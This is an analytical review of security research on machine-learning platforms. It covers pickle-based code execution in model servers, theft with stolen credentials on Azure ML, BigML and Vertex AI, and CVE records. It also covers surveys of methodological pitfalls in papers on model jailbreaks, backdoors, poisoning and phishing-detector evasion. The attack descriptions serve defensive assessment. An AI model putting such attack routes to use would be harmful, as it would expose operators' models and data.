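An attacker who controls the server on which a model runs can steal or replace the model without having to fool it. The server is part of what the industry calls an MLOps (machine learning operations) platform, which also includes the software for preparing data, training models and storing the finished files. Evidence about the security of these platforms comes mostly from case reports, in which a security company describes flaws it found in particular products. These reports rarely include a success rate, so customers of another vendor can only ask whether their own platform has the same flaw and whether an attacker could reach it.

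Many reports cite a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that identifies a software flaw and usually lists the affected versions. Readers can use these entries to check some of the reports' claims, which is worth doing because the companies that publish them often sell protection against the flaws.

### Flaws in six open-source platforms

In *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), JFrog, which sells software for managing and scanning code, examined six popular open-source platforms that organizations install on their own networks. The research led to more than 20 CVEs. JFrog distinguishes inherent vulnerabilities, which result from the design of a format or process, from implementation vulnerabilities, which are faults that a product's developers can patch.

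| Weakness | JFrog's category | Where JFrog found it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files that can run code when someone loads them | Inherent | Most model formats in use, including pickle and Keras H5 |
| Datasets that can run code when someone loads them | Inherent | One library, Hugging Face Datasets |
| Notebooks whose displayed output can run code | Inherent | JupyterLab, a popular tool among data scientists |
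| No login check in the default configuration | Implementation | Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow |
| All models in the same container (an isolated compartment for running software) | Implementation | Seldon Core, but not KServe |

The weakness in model files affects the most products. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. Every platform that loads pickle files from untrusted sources therefore has this problem, regardless of vendor.

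How much damage a malicious model can do depends on the platform. JFrog's researchers got their own code to run on both model-serving platforms they examined, KServe and Seldon Core. KServe kept the models apart, so the researchers could not reach other models or data without a further flaw, such as one in the operating system. On Seldon Core, one malicious model could steal or alter all the others in its container.

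JFrog writes that inherent vulnerabilities have no patches or CVEs, while implementation vulnerabilities should get both, but its own examples don't fit this distinction neatly. Hugging Face reduced the inherent risk in its dataset library by changing a default, and since version 2.20.0 users must explicitly allow a dataset to run code. Missing login checks count as implementation flaws, yet most cases did not get a CVE.

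Ray, a platform for running computing jobs, accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it, and this weakness received a CVE. Ray's maintainers dispute the CVE because their documentation says that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. JFrog calls this requirement unreasonable and cites research by the security company Oligo, which found that attackers had exploited the weakness on thousands of servers. The two sides agree about what Ray does but disagree about who is responsible for securing it. A CVE count can therefore leave out a weakness that several platforms share and include a small coding error in one of them.

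### Stolen credentials on Azure ML, BigML and Vertex AI

IBM's security-testing team, X-Force Red, studied three hosted platforms. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe attacks that all begin with valid credentials stolen from a customer.

| Platform | Source of the stolen credentials | What the attacker takes | Some of the advice to customers |
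|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure ML | A data scientist deceived by phishing | Models | Isolate the network and limit access by role |
| BigML | A key left in a public code repository | Private datasets | Replace keys often and restrict what each one can do |
| Google's Vertex AI | An engineer's workstation | Models that the engineer can access | Give users only the access they need and keep audit logs |

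None of the three scenarios requires a fault in the vendor's code. The platform treats the attacker as the employee whose credentials were stolen and gives them whatever access the customer configured for that employee. Two customers of the same vendor can therefore face very different losses from the same theft. The finding should hold for any platform that lets authorized users download models or data. For the same reason, it does not help a customer decide which of the three vendors is safer.

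Hawkins and Thompson use "model extraction" to mean stealing a model by downloading it, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed models on BigML from answers to queries. Hiding confidence values therefore has no effect on theft by downloading.

BigML's access keys never expire, so a leaked key keeps working until the customer replaces it. This weakness comes from the product, but the damage from a leak depends partly on the customer, because BigML also offers keys with narrower permissions.

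CVE-2023-23382 is more clearly the vendor's fault. Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro found that some Azure ML resources recorded credentials in plain text. Hawkins and Thompson mention this finding as earlier work but did not test it.

Later accounts do not clearly separate flaws in the platforms from attacks that use stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* describes Vertex AI as "vulnerable to attacks involving phishing and privilege escalation", although the phishing in IBM's scenario targets the customer's staff. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, also calls the three platforms vulnerable but mentions that the attacker needs valid credentials.

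The premise that credentials leak is realistic. CloudSEK's *AI Infrastructure as a Strategic Target in Modern Cyber Conflict* reports that 48 hours of scanning found over 100 exposed sets of credentials and more than 80 publicly accessible MLOps deployments. These counts do not show what share of customers leak credentials, or whether that share differs between vendors.

IBM has since extended the work. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes the theft and poisoning of models in companies' training environments. In IBM's slides of the same title (2025), the team announces that its testing tool now supports more platforms and includes rules for detecting such attacks on Azure ML and Amazon's SageMaker. This supports the view that the attack depends little on the vendor.

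### A shared flaw and a product-specific flaw

Llama Stack is Meta's software for building applications on language models. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), early versions used the pickle format for messages between programs, which could have let an attacker run code on the server. Meta switched to JSON, which contains only data.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly the same pattern in other inference servers, the programs that run models and answer requests. All of them used pickle with the ZeroMQ messaging library and did not check who had sent a message.

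| Software | CVE | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, unaffected engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another format |
| SGLang | None cited | Incomplete fixes, according to Oligo |
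| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None cited | Still vulnerable when Oligo published its report |

The second Llama Stack flaw was a coding error. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025), one function accepted parameters without verifying them, which could also have let an attacker run code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025) shows that Meta itself registered the flaw in September 2025, and Meta fixed it in version 0.2.20. The two flaws could have had the same result for a Llama Stack user, but the first is a reason to check any software that receives pickle messages over a network, while the second is a reason to check only Llama Stack and any program that has copied the function.

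Oligo attributes the spread of the shared flaw to copied code. Its evidence is strongest for SGLang, whose affected file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". It also reports that Modular borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but Oligo does not show that the other projects copied from Meta. ZeroMQ's Python library offers a convenient function that uses pickle, so Meta and NVIDIA may have made the same mistake independently. If so, looking for copied files would miss some affected products.

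Coding errors of the same type also turn up in unrelated products. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes failures to restrict which files a user may read in two products, Weave and Mage. The two errors were separate, so the Weave patch did not protect Mage's users. Avoiding a dangerous format does not remove such errors. The second part of the series reports vulnerabilities in software that handles "safe" model formats, which are designed not to run code.

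### Checking the claims against the records

The vulnerability records are less alarming in several places than the report by Oligo, which sells a product that detects attacks of the ShadowMQ type. Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as critical and says the move to the new engine fixed it. *CVE-2025-30165*, the entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that the flaw affects only the old engine, and only when a customer spreads one model over several machines. The maintainers did not expect this arrangement to be common. They decided not to repair the old engine and advised anyone still using it this way to secure the network.

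OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, a later entry in a database of open-source flaws, nevertheless lists vLLM 0.10.0 as fixed. Both entries could be right if the developers removed the old code instead of repairing it.

Oligo reports that NVD scored the TensorRT-LLM flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but the only score in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) is NVIDIA's 8.8. The Hacker News lists scores of 6.3 and 9.3 for Meta's flaw, so Oligo may have attached the higher one to the wrong product. Oligo also describes the TensorRT-LLM flaw as remote code execution, whereas according to the GCVE record an attacker needs local access to the server.

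Severity scores are also hard to compare across vendors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the Llama Stack flaw 6.3, assuming an attack over the network with limited damage. NVIDIA assumed local access and severe damage for its score of 8.8. The gap may reflect differences between the assessors as much as between the products, as with attack success rates from different judges.

Oligo lists companies that have adopted SGLang, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS, to illustrate the potential impact. A company on this list may use SGLang only for research, or may keep the affected connections on a closed internal network. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but says only that some clearly belonged to inference servers. The report gives customers of a listed company good reason to ask which serving software and version the company runs, and whether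 outsiders can reach its internal connections.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports list the products in which researchers found flaws, but seldom include the number they examined without finding any. In *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, JFrog reports 22 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. Those 15 could be all the projects its researchers examined, or only a quarter of them if they examined 60. The published count therefore can't show how likely an untested project is to have a flaw.

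JFrog and IBM's choice of products adds to the problem. Both chose popular platforms, so their findings are relevant to many customers, but the platforms are not a random sample. A feature with no reported flaw may still be unsafe. Menashe jokes in *From MLOps to MLOops*, the slides for JFrog's conference talk, that the team had not broken the platforms' auxiliary features "yet".

JFrog argues that machine-learning platforms are immature, partly because the MLflow platform had 38 critical or high-severity CVEs in two years, compared with 11 for Jenkins, an older tool for building software. The conclusion may be right, but the counts also depend on how hard people searched for flaws. If both products had 100 such flaws, researchers would still have reported these counts if they had found only 38 in MLflow and 11 in Jenkins.

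Payments can influence which flaws people look for. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) covers 6,427 reports from huntr, a program that pays people who find flaws in open-source software. Since 2023, huntr has concentrated on AI projects and paid more for their flaws than it used to pay for others. Of the AI flaws reported, 72.2% were rated high or critical, compared with 24.6% of all 2022 entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Flaws in AI software may be more severe, but people paid to find flaws may also concentrate on severe ones.

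In the same preliminary study, 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed, compared with 0.3% of the others. Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that AI flaws are harder to repair. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the comparison group came from projects with reports disclosed between 2021 and 2023, whose maintainers had probably had more time to fix the flaws.

The public records are also incomplete. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in their collection were missing from NVD. Flaws in hosted services can be even harder to track. JFrog found that on the hosted platform ZenML Cloud, a user with view-only access to a customer's system could become its administrator. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly, but it got no CVE because it was in a cloud application. The Azure ML flaw did get one, so practice varies. A vendor with few CVEs may have secure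 software, or may have fixed flaws in its hosted service without a public record.

Patches also limit how long a finding applies. NVIDIA fixed the pickle flaw in version 0.18.2 of TensorRT-LLM, so the original report does not describe later versions. But a patch for one flaw does not rule out others of the same type. In May 2026, about a year after the first flaw was published, MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) recorded another in how TensorRT-LLM handles untrusted data. NVIDIA told users that month to update to version 1.2.1 (*Security Bulletin*, 2026). Organizations that run the software themselves can check which version they have, while customers of a hosted service usually have to ask the vendor.

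## Surveys of published security studies

Reviewers have to assess many papers by the same criteria to find out how often researchers claim more than they have tested. Evertz and colleagues, who measured how attack success changes with a model's snapshot and quantization, also carried out such a review.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

The review covers papers presented in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four leading software engineering conferences. A keyword search produced more than 1,000 candidates, and the team kept the 72 whose main contribution depended on a language model. About half of these study the security or safety of language models themselves. The others use language models for security work, such as finding flaws in code.

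Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls and then discussed their differences. They referred 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group. The table counts pitfalls rated as fully present, partly present or likely present. Reviewers used "likely present" when the evidence was strong but indirect.

| Pitfall | What it means | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
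|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its findings to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | All models get the same prompt, or one too simple for the task | 23 | 5 |
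| Spurious correlations | The model relies on irrelevant features of the data | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checked training data from the internet for tampering | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | Nobody checked the labels that a language model produced | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse | The model learned from text that language models wrote | 10 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of all the cases. Both figures depend heavily on model ambiguity, which affected 62 papers. Without it, the share discussed would be about 21%. None of the 62 papers discussed their model ambiguity, but this may be less significant than it seems, because researchers who notice a missing version number will usually add it instead of discussing its absence.

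### The surrogate fallacy and model ambiguity

A paper commits the surrogate fallacy when it extends findings about specific language models to other models, or to language models in general, without enough testing. For example, researchers might test an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and claim that it also works on GPT models. A paper also commits the fallacy if it makes claims about untested forms of quantization, or about a vendor's website based on tests of its programming interface.

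Evertz and colleagues found the fallacy in 34 of the 72 papers (47.2%). It was fully present in 14, partly present in 19 and likely present in one. Reviewers counted only explicit claims as full cases and marked vague statements about what "LLMs" can or cannot do as partial ones. Some of the partial cases may therefore be loose wording rather than a mistaken inference.

The reviewers also agreed less about this pitfall than about any other. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

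κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e the rate expected by chance. The value was 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy and 0.69 for model ambiguity. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, these values correspond to agreement on about 64% and 85% of papers. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion, but another team could easily arrive at a figure some way from 47%.

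Model ambiguity means that a paper gives too little detail to identify the model it tested. One missing detail is enough, such as the snapshot of a hosted model or the quantization level of a downloaded one. The pitfall was fully present in 53 papers, and another 9 left out details for only some of their models, for a total of 86% of the papers surveyed. Some of these omissions may be harmless, but others are not, since the success rate of the team's own attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than tripled from one snapshot to the next.

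The two pitfalls make each other worse. Readers have to know which service the researchers tested before they can apply a finding to another service.

### Why a pitfall does not make a conclusion false

Evertz and colleagues assessed the papers' methods and did not rerun their experiments. A paper that claims a jailbreak tested only on Llama also works on GPT may still be right, since attacks often transfer, but it has not provided the evidence. Similarly, a paper that names only "GPT-4" can still prove that some version of GPT-4 had a weakness, but readers cannot repeat the test on the same version or tell whether a later success rate shows a change.

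Suspected data leakage may turn out not to exist, as the team's own experiment suggests. Of the 47 papers with this pitfall, 27 were only "likely" cases, for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. The team checked whether seven models had memorized PrimeVul, a public collection of software flaws, by giving them the first half of a text and asking for the rest. None of the models could complete any of 100 programmers' notes or 100 pieces of code. This makes serious leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can learn from data without being able to recite it. Leakage can matter when it occurs, since adding 20% of the test data to a model's training data raised its F-score by 0.08 to 0.11 in a separate experiment.

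### Thirty-one articles on cloud-hosted models

An older review specifically about cloud services, *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020), searched the literature up to June 2020 and selected 31 articles from 4,384 results. Nineteen were about attacks, six about defences and six about both.

The articles cover many services, including Google's video analysis and speech recognition, Microsoft's emotion recognition, IBM's image recognition, BigML, and YouTube's copyright filter. The attacks include adversarial examples, model extraction, membership inference and backdoors. Images are the most common type of data, and about a third of the articles used the MNIST digits. Others used voice commands, hospital records or spam emails.

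Only about half of the 19 attack articles name a commercial machine-learning service as a target. In others, researchers tested their own models, as Gu and colleagues did when they built backdoors into classifiers for digits and street signs. "Cloud-hosted" therefore often describes where an attack might happen rather than what the researchers attacked. Only four of the articles clearly list targets from more than one company, including the 2016 studies by Tramèr and colleagues and by Shokri and colleagues. The review ends too early to cover jailbreaks or prompt injection.

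Qayyum and colleagues also found that each attack was limited to a specific setting, and that most defences addressed one attack without considering that the attacker might adapt. They found little work on how to measure a hosted model's robustness.

The review is more useful as a guide to the early literature than as evidence about how well attacks work. It does not assess the quality of the studies, for lack of time. It also leaves out the 2016 attacks by Papernot and colleagues on Amazon, Google and MetaMind, which seem to meet its criteria. One table lists photographs of flowers and traffic signs as data for the extraction attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, who used neither. This is probably a copying error, since the same data appear in another article's entry.

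### Attacks in research and attacks in practice

A finding that holds for every vendor may still matter little if nobody uses the attack it describes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research on adversarial machine learning has diverged from what attackers do. Many researchers use a model's gradients to find a small change to an input that fools the model. Attackers look for the easiest way past a whole system, of which the model is only one part.

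One review covered all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems. Most (89%) studied only neural networks, 63% used images as their data, and 27% did not mention costs.

#### Evidence from real systems

Facebook's defence against spam shows why results for a single model may not apply to a service. Its four layers look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and forbidden content. Researchers usually attack a content classifier like the one in the last layer. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries might never reach that classifier, because the first layer blocks automated requests. A blocked attacker also cannot tell which layer was responsible, and so does not know what to change.

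To study attackers, the team examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the image (20). These tricks don't require gradients, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not prove how the attackers had made the pages.

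The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would omit any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless. A successful gradient-based attack could produce such a page. The logs are good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

The team also searched the AI Incident Database, which had over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts fit the argument, but victims may not notice or report such attacks, or may describe them in other words.

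In a 2021 competition, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that all seven detectors would miss them, and four teams succeeded completely. The winners needed only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, while one person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries, a common measure of the effort an attack takes, does not account for the attacker's time and expertise. The dates are only a rough measure of effort, however, since the winners made their first submission on day 31 and were watching their rivals' scores. In studies of model extraction, too, an attack that needs few queries may still take considerable time or expertise.

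#### Preparing for attacks that nobody has seen

Many researchers reply that defenders have to plan for the worst case, because attackers may adopt better methods later. In a Twitter discussion in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should prioritize adversarial examples when detectors already missed many attacks that were more common. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, answered that such work can uncover blind spots and force attackers to use more resources. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin had large-scale attacks in mind while academic papers tend to consider subtle ones.

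They accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they want companies to weigh the likelihood and damage of an attack against the cost of defence. In simplified form, a defence is worth its price if

(p₀ − p₁) · D > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities of a successful attack without and with the defence, D is the damage and C the yearly cost. If a successful attack would cost a company $10 million, a defence for $50,000 a year pays off when it lowers the probability by more than half a percentage point.

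Both sides could accept this rule and still disagree about p₀. A company that has never seen the attack may put it near zero, while a researcher who expects attackers to improve may put it at several percent. Incident records cannot resolve this disagreement, because they contain only attacks that someone has tried and noticed. CAISI's agent hijacking tests support the researcher's view, because new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded far more often than existing ones. However, the tests do not show how many attackers would make the effort to develop new attacks.

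### What researchers should report

The reviews recommend practices that would make it easier to judge how far a finding applies. Evertz and colleagues ask researchers to report:

- the exact identifier of a hosted model, the date of access, and whether they used the programming interface or the website
- the source, file version and quantization level of a downloaded model, and any further training
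- the prompts, the generation settings and any processing of the answers
- how often people agreed with one another when they checked a sample of the labels that a language model had produced

They also advise researchers to limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they have tested a diverse and representative set.

Such details can help readers resolve errors, including one in the team's own paper. The list of models for the quantization experiment includes Llama 2 7B twice and omits CodeLlama 7B, although the team tested both. The two entries have different file identifiers, so a reader can look up which one is CodeLlama. Full disclosure is often impossible for hosted models. The same list gives the quantization of every OpenAI model as "not disclosed by provider", so the snapshot and the date are the best a researcher can offer.

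Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to specify what the attacker knows about each component of a system and can do to it. They advise against the terms "white-box" and "black-box" because researchers use them inconsistently. Hui and colleagues, for example, describe an attacker who knows everything about a model except its training data as "gray-box", while Shan and colleagues call a similar attacker "white-box". Success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore be hard to compare because the attackers had quite different knowledge, in addition to the differences in attempts and judges. Apruzzese and colleagues also recommend estimating the human effort behind an attack and publishing the code. Of the 88 papers, 51% published their code.

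Most evidence on whether researchers follow such advice comes from software engineering, and most of the papers it covers appeared before Evertz and colleagues published their recommendations in December 2025. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) examined 177 papers that used language models. The share that reported any generation settings rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 49.1% in 2024 and 57.8% in 2025. The share with an official badge for making their materials available hardly changed over the same years, at 18.8%, 16.4% and 20.0%. Nine papers contained broken links.

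Better reporting does not guarantee that anyone can repeat a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that 8 of 85 articles did not name the model they had used. Only five of 69 studies were suitable for reproduction, and of those five attempts, two partly succeeded and three failed. In at least four studies, researchers encountered models that the vendor had retired, a problem that a complete description of the experiment would not have solved.
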